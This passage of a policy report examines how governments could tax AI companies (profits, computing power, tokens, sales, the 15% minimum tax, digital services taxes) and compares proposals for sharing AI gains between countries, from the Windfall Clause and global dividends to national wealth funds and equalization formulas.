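*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds a similar timing problem in a theoretical model where a single company sells AI. Early on, the company's profit grows more slowly than the losses of the workers whom AI replaces, so a tax on that profit cannot compensate them. The government must also tax the workers whose wages AI raises. Later, the profit becomes large enough to fund the compensation on its own. The model has no separate chip maker, so it leaves out the kind of company that now earns the most.

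### Source and residence

Countries can claim tax on a company's foreign profits where the income arises (source taxation) or where the company or its owner is based (residence taxation). Tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. Diplomats developed this rule in the 1920s, when a company usually needed staff and premises abroad to serve many customers there.

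An AI developer can make a large profit from customers in a country that can tax little of that profit. Suppose a developer sells £1 billion of subscriptions a year to British customers through an Irish subsidiary and makes £300 million of profit on them. Its London office, which only promotes the product, costs £50 million a year to run. The group pays the office those costs plus 10%, so the office has £5 million of taxable profit. Britain taxes that at 25% and collects £1.25 million. The other £295 million is taxable in Ireland or in the developer's home country.

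How much profit is taxable in the home country and how much in Ireland depends on what the Irish subsidiary pays its parent for the right to sell the model. If the home country taxes profit at 25% and Ireland at 15%, the group saves £10 million for every £100 million it reports in Ireland instead, a practice known as profit shifting. Tax authorities require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but nobody sells the rights to a leading model on an open market, so there is no price to compare. Stricter enforcement might move profit from Ireland to the home country without giving Britain anything.

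The home country can tax an AI company or its shareholders, but it can also miss much of the profit if it taxes only the shareholders. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 70% of the income from American shares escapes federal tax on individuals, because foreigners, pension accounts and endowments hold the shares. If the United States doesn't tax an AI company itself, it will therefore miss most of the profit.

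### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

Wossnig simulates an economy under each condition, with 2,000 people who earn wages and own shares. Every payment by one party is income for another. Over 600 periods, machines take over about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of cognitive ones. Robots earn an ordinary return, which competition drives toward zero, but AI earns a lasting rent equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. Local companies pay this rent to the AI's owner as a license fee, which they deduct from their taxable profit.

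Wossnig uses Britain as the example of an importing country. About 13% of its output leaves as license fees every period, and corporation tax raises almost nothing. The foreign owner invests the fees in British companies and ends up owning 69% of the country's capital.

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Capital owned abroad, % |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0.0 | 69 |
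| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48 |
| 30% tax on license fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |

*Source: Wossnig. Averages for the automated economy; ownership is at the end of the simulation.*

In a country that owns the AI, the rent stays in the country and goes to people who already own shares. The Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.60 there, compared with 0.54 in the importing country, because the richest beneficiaries live outside the importing country. An annual wealth tax of 5% in the owning country removes roughly that difference. The importing country cannot use the same tax because the owner and the intellectual property are both outside its jurisdiction.

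The levy on AI revenue raises the same amount wherever the servers are, but it raises less if the owner can shift the rent on paper to an affiliate in a low-tax country. With strong taxes in place, making the rent easier to shift cuts the importing country's revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. The owner might also offer less AI in response to the tax. In a version of the model that includes this response, output is about 22% lower, but revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate tested.

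These numbers are best read as illustrations. Corporation tax fails in the simulation because Wossnig assumes that the rent is a deductible fee and that other profits disappear. In an economy of Britain's size, an AI rent of 13% of output would be more than $500 billion a year, over ten times OpenAI's current worldwide revenue. The 69% figure also assumes that the owner reinvests all the rent in Britain. If the owner takes it home as goods instead, foreign ownership falls to zero, but Britain has less capital and its output is about 30% lower.

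A country that hosts AI companies and their owners can tax profits, dividends and wealth, while one that only buys AI has to tax either the sale or the payment as it leaves the country. Treaties often prevent the tax on payments. Wossnig's 30% tax on license fees is well above what most treaties allow, and the treaty between Britain and the United States sets the rate on royalties at zero. The basic asymmetry between hosts and buyers doesn't depend on the simulation, because the British subscription example shows it too.

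### Taxes on profits, computing power, tokens and sales

Most proposals for taxing AI use one of four bases. A token is a unit of model output, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers usually charge business customers by the token.

| Tax on | Who can collect it | Who probably bears it | How companies can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Countries where the company is based or books its profit | Mostly shareholders, if the profit is rent | Shift profit to a low-tax affiliate; deduct past losses |
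| Computing power | Countries that host data centers | Data center owners at first, later developers and users | Build elsewhere; own the computers, if the tax covers only rented ones |
| Tokens | Countries where the users are | Mostly users, unless the developer has market power | Run a downloaded model privately; count tokens differently |
| Sales | Countries where the customers are | As for tokens | Bundle AI with untaxed products; misreport where customers are |

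A tax on profits comes closest to taxing rent, but a special tax on AI profits requires separating them from a company's other earnings. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) mention two ways to do this. Companies could report AI profits separately or put their AI business in its own subsidiary. Either would give a company such as Google a reason to assign more costs and less income to AI.

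A higher tax on all large profits avoids that problem. Clausing proposes raising the US federal rate from 21% to 27% for corporations with income above $5 million, and to 29.7% for those above $50 million. Less than 0.5% of profitable corporations would pay the top rate, but they have about 89% of the tax base. The proposal would also make the tax more like a tax on rent. Together with stricter taxes on foreign income, the plan would raise an estimated $4 trillion from 2030 to 2039. It would apply to Nvidia now and to the model developers if they become profitable, and all the revenue would go to the United States.

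Computing power is easier to locate than profit. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the United States, according to Faivre and Cen. Utilities already meter this electricity, but their readings don't show how much goes to AI rather than other uses, such as video streaming. A tax on rented computing would cover both training and using models, but the largest companies could avoid it by running their own data centers, unless it also covered internal use.

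Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing computing power for a different reason. Anyone with enough money can build more of it, so a tax on it reduces investment, as a tax on factories does. They make an exception for any rent that chip producers earn. That exception fits Nvidia better than a cloud company with many competitors. But only a government with a claim on the chip maker's profit can tax that rent.

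Governments can tax tokens and sales where the customer lives. A 3% levy on OpenAI's latest quarterly revenue would raise about $300 million worldwide, even though the company lost money. Because a sales levy is due whether or not a company makes a profit, it is not a tax on rent. It gives governments dependable revenue but is harsh on companies that are still losing money.

Who bears the levy depends on competition. Suppose serving a customer costs a developer $20 a month, including a normal return, and competition keeps the price at $20. A 10% levy then forces the price up to about $22. If the service costs $5 and the developer charges $20 because it has no close rival, it may absorb most of the levy, since a much higher price would drive customers away. An importing country therefore collects more of the levy from foreign rent, and less from its own residents, when developers have market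 power.

They already have one tax of this kind, VAT. Britain charges 20% VAT on digital services. In the earlier example, if households bought half of the £1 billion of subscriptions, Britain would collect £100 million of VAT, compared with £1.25 million of corporation tax. Businesses usually recover the VAT they pay, and households probably bear most of the rest through higher prices.

### The argument over token taxes

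Irwin and colleagues propose token taxes, which would tax AI where people use it. If a customer in Argentina paid $1 for model output and the tax was 10%, the developer would owe Argentina 10 cents, wherever the data center was. Small developers would be exempt.

The tax authority would first rely on cloud providers, which run the models, to check the developer's token count against their own logs. If they couldn't verify the count, the authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two steps. A developer can split the same text into fewer tokens, and some models produce long chains of reasoning that customers never see.

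Much of this would be unnecessary if the tax were a percentage of the customer's bill, because the authority could check invoices and payments, as it does for VAT. Counting matters mainly for a tax of a fixed amount per token. A worse problem with a fixed amount is that it becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. Wossnig recounts an objection by the commentator Dave Friedman that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a price of $10, but 1,000% of a price of 10 cents.

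A percentage tax still misses companies that download an open model and run it on their own computers, since they receive no bill for the output. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardware through an international register of advanced chips, but that would be far more intrusive than a sales tax. They prefer token taxes to taxes on the calculations a computer performs, partly because a developer that produced the same text with half the calculations would owe half as much tax under the latter.

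Supporters also disagree about whether to tax business use. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt it because a tax on what companies use in production distorts how they produce. VAT on the final product would still cover AI's contribution to it. But if the aim is to slow the replacement of workers or make up for lost payroll taxes, exempting business use leaves the activity that causes the problem untaxed. Faivre and Cen therefore consider a tax on companies' own use of AI, and warn that taxing only what companies buy from outside developers could encourage them to build models in-house.

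*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares taxes on capital, computing power, energy, consumption and AI services, along with plans to give everyone a share of capital, and finds that a token tax does least to reduce inequality. In its model, production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, AI becomes abundant because it can be copied onto any available computer. Computers and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on AI software therefore applies to a share of income that approaches zero.

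That result holds for the long run. In the short run, Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because even fewer people own AI companies than own capital.

Wossnig expects the lasting rent to go to the owner of the model, who will keep charging a markup after competition has eliminated the return on hardware. Growiec and colleagues expect the reverse. Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's losses currently fit the second view better, but they don't settle the question, because Nvidia's margins may reflect a temporary shortage and weak competition, and OpenAI is spending heavily in the hope of gaining market power later.

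The two papers also measure different things. Growiec and colleagues study how a tax changes inequality among a country's residents, whereas an importing country may mainly want revenue from a foreign seller. Their framework treats software and hardware as separate purchases, but a customer pays one price for a model's output and the computing behind it. A percentage tax on that price would therefore still apply to the hardware owner's earnings, even if the software became almost free.

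Korinek and Lockwood match each tax to a stage of AI development, which helps in choosing among them. They favor taxes on consumption, including token taxes and digital services taxes on final users, as long as people remain the main consumers. Taxes on computing power become important only if AI systems come to own most capital and use much of the economy's output for their own purposes, so that little of it is sold through shops or subscriptions. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

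A percentage tax on final sales of AI is the easiest of these options for an importing country to administer today. It may raise little revenue beyond what ordinary VAT already raises, and it does not tax chip makers' profits.

### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on two changes to how they tax multinationals. One was the minimum tax that led Switzerland to create its top-up tax. The other would have moved some taxing rights to the countries where the companies' customers are.

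The minimum tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million and exempts some profit based on their payroll and physical assets. A low-tax country can collect the top-up tax itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, a backstop lets other participating countries collect it and divide the money according to the group's employees and physical assets in each country. A country where the group has only customers collects nothing at any of these stages.

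The agreement therefore limits how much a company can save by shifting profit, but it is not a system for sharing revenue with importing countries. It also gives low-tax countries a strong reason to collect the top-up tax before another country does.

The EU adopted the minimum tax unanimously in late 2022, and many countries began applying it over the next two years. Clausing writes that the tax was on course to cover nearly all multinational income by 2026, because the backstop could reach companies whose home countries refused to join. In 2025 the Trump administration rejected the agreement and threatened countries that applied it to American companies. Republicans in Congress proposed a "revenge tax" on investors from those countries, then dropped it when the other members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, promised to exempt American companies.

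The wider group of countries accepted a revised agreement in early 2026. This "side-by-side" arrangement in effect exempts American groups from the backstop, and other countries give up their right to tax those groups' foreign affiliates through intermediate parent companies. A host country can still apply its own 15% minimum to profits earned there, so Ireland can keep collecting it from American AI companies. But if a country taxes an American company's profits at 5%, other participating countries can no longer collect the difference.

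The United States has minimum taxes of its own. The main one on foreign income averages a company's taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in a tax haven. Clausing would replace it with a minimum of about 23% to 25% in each country and have the United States adopt the backstop. She warns that the present exemption could undermine the whole agreement if other countries see their own companies as disadvantaged and start cutting rates again. Since most leading AI companies outside China are American, the exemption covers much of the industry.

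### The plan to move profits to customers' countries

The other half of the 2021 agreement came closer to sharing AI rents. It would have covered roughly the hundred largest and most profitable multinationals, those with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin would become taxable in the countries where their customers are:

25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

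Nvidia's latest quarter illustrates how this would work. Ten percent of its revenue was $11.6 billion, and its net income exceeded that by $53.7 billion. 25% of the excess is about $13.4 billion. The rule itself would apply to a full year and to profit before tax, which was higher than net income.

At a rate of 20%, the countries that received this $13.4 billion of tax base would collect about $2.7 billion in tax. Countries that now tax the profit would have to give relief, so most of that tax would be a transfer between governments rather than an extra cost to Nvidia.

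But many of Nvidia's customers are American. The draft rules assign the sale of a component to the country where the buyer receives the finished product, here usually a server in a data center. If these sales followed the location of AI computing power, 72% of which has gone to the United States since 2022, only about $3.8 billion of the tax base would go to other countries. At a 20% tax rate, those countries would together collect about $750 million for the quarter. A country that uses AI heavily but relies on data centers abroad would get almost nothing.

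OpenAI would contribute nothing while it loses money. If it later earned large profits, the rule would suit importing countries much better, because its customers are spread around the world and it sells to many of them directly.

The plan stalled because it required a treaty that could not take effect without the United States. The text, which negotiators published in October 2023, required ratification by at least 30 countries, including the home countries of most of the companies it covered. Too many of those companies were American to meet that condition without the United States, where treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Countries missed a deadline to sign in mid-2024, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 agreement had no force in the United States.

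Even if the United States had not opposed it, the plan would have reallocated only a quarter of the profit above the margin and none of the profit below it. Some developing countries thought they would gain too little, since they would also have had to give up digital services taxes.

### Digital services taxes and retaliation

Digital services taxes apply to a company's revenue from local users, whether or not it has an office in the country. Several governments introduced them while waiting for an international agreement. Britain has charged 2% since 2020 on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Selling access to an AI model does not clearly fit any of these categories, so countries that want to tax AI companies this way may need to rewrite their laws.

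The United States regards these taxes as discriminatory, because most of the companies that pay them are American. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated countries including France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and prepared tariffs of 25%, which it suspended during the international talks. In early 2025 Trump ordered officials to renew the investigations. Wossnig reports that by mid-2026 Canada had repealed its tax, India had dropped a similar levy and Italy had agreed to reform its own. Britain's tax looked like a possible concession in trade talks, and France, which wanted a higher rate, had been warned of retaliation.

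A digital services tax may raise a few hundred million dollars, while a retaliatory tariff can hurt exporters of cars or wine that have nothing to do with technology. Small countries that sell a lot to the United States are especially exposed. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist this pressure better, and point to the EU, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But an EU tax needs every member's consent, which those laws didn't, and Ireland has already promised to oppose the digital levy now under discussion.

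American threats do not show that every form of these taxes is unfair. A tax that applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, such as VAT, is much harder to attack as discriminatory than one with thresholds that only a few American companies exceed. The disadvantage is that local AI companies would also have to pay it.

Wossnig describes another option, in which an importing country encourages the use of open models that anyone can download and run. This could reduce the prices that foreign developers can charge, and local users would then receive the rent as savings. No government would collect revenue from it, and the United States would have no tax to retaliate against.

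### Talks at the United Nations

Many developing countries wanted to move tax negotiations away from the OECD, where they felt rich countries had written the rules. In December 2024, 119 countries voted at the UN General Assembly to start work on a framework convention on international tax cooperation. Nine voted against it, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and EU members abstained. The United States walked out of the first meeting, in February 2025.

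Negotiators are due to finish a general convention and two protocols, which countries can join separately, in 2027. One protocol deals with disputes, and the other covers income from cross-border services. The services protocol matters more for AI because it could let a country tax payments to a foreign developer that has no office there.

Since 2021, the UN's model tax treaty has included a clause that lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services at a low rate. But the clause applies only if two governments put it into their own treaty, and a government whose companies sell the services has little reason to agree. A protocol could settle the question for all its members at once.

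A protocol would not bind the United States, which could keep relying on its existing treaties and on tariffs. It could still affect payments that pass through Ireland or other countries where AI companies have subsidiaries, if those countries joined. By joining, Ireland would agree to let its partners tax income that it now taxes itself.

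## What has been proposed for sharing AI gains between countries?

Under most taxes on AI, each country would keep what it collected, and a poor country with no AI companies and few paying customers would collect very little. Some researchers have therefore proposed common funds or shared tax rules, and others would give poor countries access to the technology instead of money. The plans involving the largest sums are for national funds, which would pay only a country's own citizens.

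### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal, suggests that AI companies legally commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation rate rises in steps, like income tax rates, as a company's profit grows as a share of world output.

| Annual profit, % of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
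|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% |
| Above 10 | 50% |

In the proposal's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 prices. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

World output is now about $120 trillion, so donations would start at a profit of about $120 billion. If Nvidia repeated its latest quarterly profit for a full year, it would owe about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of that year's profit. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

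The low rates are meant to persuade companies to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profit in their example would expect signing to cost $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. American courts let directors give to charity when they expect the company to benefit, and judge the decision by what directors knew at the time. The promise is therefore easiest to justify while enormous profits still look unlikely. A company close to earning them would be giving away much more in expected value, and its shareholders would have better grounds to object.

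O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, and would let a company donate less under the clause if its taxes were already high. But the clause needs only the company's consent, so it can be adopted without the political majority a tax requires. The donated money could also cross borders, which tax revenue rarely does.

The proposal specifies in detail who pays, but not who receives the money. It says only that the distributors should be effective, accountable, acceptable to the companies and seen as legitimate. Its proponents also worry that companies could use accounting or loopholes in the contract to avoid paying.

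Only OpenAI had a comparable rule by early 2025, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025). OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. When it restructured in October 2025, it abolished the cap and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit has no formula for dividing any gains from those shares between countries.

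Theorists have also used the idea to study AI races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who may release a powerful AI system before testing it properly, because each fears the other will take the whole market. If the two share the gains equally, neither has a reason to hurry. That result depends on the loser getting a large share. A clause that paid the world's poor would leave the loser with almost nothing, so it would probably do much less to slow the race.

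### A dividend for every person

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a global dividend that would pay individuals instead of governments. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share AI wealth. A fund would hold assets for humanity and make regular payments, starting with the poorest communities and reaching more people as the fund grew. Yelizarova argues that everyone has a claim to part of the proceeds because AI companies built their models on public data and knowledge that people accumulated over centuries.

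Who gets paid first matters a great deal. If the $488 billion from the Windfall Clause example were split equally among today's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $60 a year. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $700, which would transform many of their lives. Nvidia's $1.4 billion would give each of them $2.

Yelizarova compares two existing dividends. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil wealth, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they are adults. A global dividend would ideally be as secure as the tribe's. But Alaska and the tribe already have governments that collect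 the revenue and know who is eligible, while a global fund would have to create ways to collect revenue and identify recipients.

Handing out such rights can fail, as it did in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova concludes that people must understand and trust a scheme before it distributes anything valuable. Paying people a dividend that they could not sell in advance would also avoid this problem.

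On funding, Yelizarova considers the original Windfall Clause insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and because the biggest winners may not be model developers. The fund could instead own shares in AI companies, or governments could contribute part of the revenue from taxes on capital or on productivity gains from AI. Developers could also require large customers that replace workers with AI to contribute, but this would work only if all competing developers did the same. The proposal is much clearer about who would receive the money than about who would pay, because the essay doesn't choose among these options.

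### A higher global tax on the largest companies

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes strengthening both parts of the 2021 international tax agreement for the largest multinationals. The countries where customers are located could tax up to half of a company's profit above a 10% margin, instead of a quarter, and the minimum tax could rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Countries would still set their own rates for smaller companies.

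The group roughly estimates that a 25% minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year more than governments now collect. It compares this with the $500 billion a year that developing countries need to deal with climate change. But little of the revenue would reach those countries, because a country where a company has only customers gets nothing from the minimum tax.

The other change would move tax revenue to customers' countries without raising the total. Doubling the share would let countries outside the United States collect about $1.5 billion from Nvidia's latest quarter, instead of about $750 million.

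Windfall Trust acknowledges that large companies might split up to stay below the thresholds and that American opposition has already stalled part of the existing agreement. It presents the plan as a long-term strategy for a time when AI has changed what voters and governments will accept.

### A United Nations fund for AI capacity

The UN Secretary-General's proposal is smaller. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) outlines a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries obtain a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

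The plan sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable internet and electricity, few experts and little computing power, while those in tier 4 develop leading models. The fund would focus on the bottom two tiers and try to move a group of countries up from tier 0 within two to four years. It could close once it had met its goals.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. Technology platforms could add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, or $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion. The UN's model for this contribution is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. France and several other countries require airlines to collect that charge, but a platform could stop donating at any time.

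Donors could also pledge payments over many years, and the fund could sell bonds against those pledges to raise the money sooner. Or creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invests the same amount in AI.

The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the proposed $3 billion fund were split equally among them, each would get about $33 million over several years, which could pay for training and a modest computing center. German states redistribute far more than $3 billion among themselves every year. The fund is development aid, and it would give poor countries no claim to more money if AI profits grew.

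### Sharing access instead of money

The main alternatives to sharing money are sharing computing power, models and training. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could pool computing power, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or pay for cloud computing for developers in poor countries. AI companies could also charge less in those countries. In early 2025 a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries.

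Access to AI is politically easier to share than money because the supplier can gain from it too. A discount may win a customer who would otherwise have bought nothing, and a government that subsidizes exports helps its own companies. The United States already finances some foreign purchases of American AI, though it approved less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. Local developers with access to models and computing power can also build tools for languages, crops and diseases that large companies neglect.

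Money, however, is more flexible than computing credits, because a government can spend it on either AI services or nurses' pay. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Free access to a model would first help city residents with good connections, so many countries may need power lines and cables more urgently than AI access.

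Some of the subsidies might also be unnecessary. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in most countries can already download capable models for free. Dennis and colleagues accept that markets may spread many of the benefits without help, though perhaps later and less evenly.

The security concerns are that a powerful model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and that more competition could lead developers to test their systems less carefully. A supplier can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the model on its own servers and limiting what users can do with it. Cloud companies can also check whether customers are using shared computing power to train dangerous systems.

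The same control makes recipients dependent. If hospitals and tax offices in a poor country rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut them off unless the country changes its policies. Dennis and colleagues also describe a government that first restricts exports, then offers to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Commentators in Tech Policy Press want arrangements that rely less on the United States and China. A country that has downloaded an open model can't be cut off from it, but nobody can take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous. Recipients could lower the risk of being cut off by using grants to buy from several competing suppliers.

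Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine these aims in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Their framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The aims can conflict, because the safest way to share a very powerful model may be to share only part of what it can do. Sharing money raises far fewer safety concerns, so governments could do so freely while keeping conditions on access to the most capable systems.

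### National funds that stop at the border

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a public fund that invests on behalf of a state or its citizens. Under the bill, companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax of half their equity to the fund, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The tax would cover data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

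Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies.

The plan depends on the companies paying large dividends. A 5% dividend on the fund's $7 trillion stake is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of 340 million people. But the shareholders who own the other half would receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its latest rate, and OpenAI is losing money. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would have less to pay out later.

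Taking shares has one clear advantage over taxing profits. A shareholder owns part of the whole company, so moving profit to an Irish subsidiary would not reduce the public's stake. But the share tax would take half of the normal return as well as half of the rent, and investors might put less money into new AI companies if they expected the government to take shares again.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government would regulate and investigate companies it partly owned. He also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already controlled.

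Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI proposed a milder version in April, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. AI companies would supply part of the initial money for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company as saying the fund would give "every citizen" a stake. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the wider aim as ensuring that advanced AI "benefits everyone", but the stakes would go to American citizens. Creating the fund would require an act of Congress. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic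 may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

People in other countries would get nothing from either fund, even though they buy the services that make the shares valuable. Some would lose money under Sanders's bill, which would, for example, halve a Canadian pension fund's stake in an American AI company. American voters would also have a new reason to oppose foreign taxes on AI companies, because those taxes would reduce their dividends.

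Other countries could set up their own funds. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). A country without leading AI companies can also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does through its oil fund. But share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, so a buyer receives rent only if the companies earn more than that. The poorest countries don't have the savings to invest this way.

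Researchers at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, make a similar distinction in *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (Yicai, 2026). They think wealth funds and taxes on capital suit countries with leading AI companies, where the main obstacle is willingness. Countries with weak AI industries depend on rents being shared across borders, and the researchers argue that these countries should also seek compensation for the data they supply.

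### How close the proposals come to equalization

| Proposal | Who pays, and on what base | Who receives, and by what key | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign, on profit above 0.1% of world output | Undecided | Courts, under a contract |
| Global dividend | Undecided; possibly AI companies, their large customers or governments | Individuals, poorest first | Undecided |
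| Progressive global corporate tax | The largest multinationals, on profit | Governments, partly by sales and partly by where profit arises | National tax authorities |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | Countries with the least AI capacity | Nobody can compel donors |
| Shared access | Suppliers and their governments, through discounts and subsidies | Users and developers, with no common key | The supplier, which can withdraw access |
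| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of AI companies, through half of the equity | Americans, in equal payments | US federal government |
| OpenAI's fund | AI companies in part; the base is open | American citizens | Would need a US law |

*Sources: O'Keefe and colleagues; Yelizarova; Windfall Trust; United Nations; Dennis and colleagues; Leddy; Noema.*

None of these proposals measures fiscal capacity, the starting point of most equalization formulas. The global corporate tax comes closest to equalization in how it raises money, because payment is compulsory and annual. But the money that goes to customers' countries is divided in proportion to sales, which favors rich countries.

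Suppose two countries, each with 50 million people, share $1 billion. Average income is $40,000 in one and $10,000 in the other, and the richer country buys nine times as much AI.

| Distribution key | Richer country, $ per resident | Poorer country, $ per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI | 18 | 2 |
| Population | 10 | 10 |
| Population, divided by the square of income | 1 | 19 |

The last key is a simplified version of the EU's draft formula for 2028 to 2034. Governments could apply it to the same tax revenue, so how a plan collects money doesn't have to determine how it divides the money.

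The UN fund measures something like need, since its tiers assess what each country lacks and the weakest countries get priority. In other respects it is the opposite of equalization, because donors choose whether to pay, recipients must meet targets, and the help is temporary.

The Windfall Clause sets rates that rise with the donor's ability to pay, and few equalization systems do this so explicitly. It has no rule for dividing the money and no way to make a company join. Sanders's fund has compulsory funding, a rule for dividing the money and a government to enforce both, but it treats all Americans alike and ignores differences between states and between countries.

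A global dividend would resemble a welfare payment more than equalization, because it would go to people rather than governments. That would avoid the problem in Nigeria, where state governments may not pass oil money on to residents. But a family that receives $700 a year can't use it to build a hospital or train a doctor. If AI also reduces the taxes that poor countries collect from workers, their governments will need money of their own to keep those services running.

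## Could equalization work between countries for AI rents?

Incomes differ far more between countries than between regions of one country. A formula that takes an eighth of Bavaria's fiscal capacity would therefore take more than half of the United States' capacity if applied between countries.

### What a German-style formula would cost

If a donor has *c* times the average fiscal capacity and the equalization rate is *r*, it gives up this share of its own capacity:

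*r*(1 − 1/*c*)

According to figures from Germany's finance ministry (BMF), Bavaria's fiscal capacity in 2025 was 1.239 times its standard. It gave up 63% of the excess, or about 12% of its capacity. The United States produces roughly $31 trillion a year with 340 million people, or $91,000 per person, while world output is about $14,600 per person. If fiscal capacity is proportional to income, the United States has 6.2 times the average and would give up 53% of its capacity at the German rate.

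If every government could raise 30% of national income in tax, the United States would pay $4.9 trillion a year, or 16% of its national income, which no American government would accept. An equalization rate of about 14.5% would reduce the payment to 12% of tax revenue, the same share that Bavaria pays, but the United States would still owe $1.1 trillion a year.

Even at that rate, the United States would contribute a larger share of its economy than Bavaria does. The German formula counts only state revenue and part of municipal revenue, so Bavaria's contribution is roughly 1.4% of its GDP. The same share of American income would be a little over $400 billion, equivalent to a rate of about 6%.

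Low rates would still help the poorest countries a lot, because they start so far behind. A country with a tenth of the average capacity would rise to 15% of the average at a rate of 6%, and to 23% at 14.5%, more than doubling its government's revenue.

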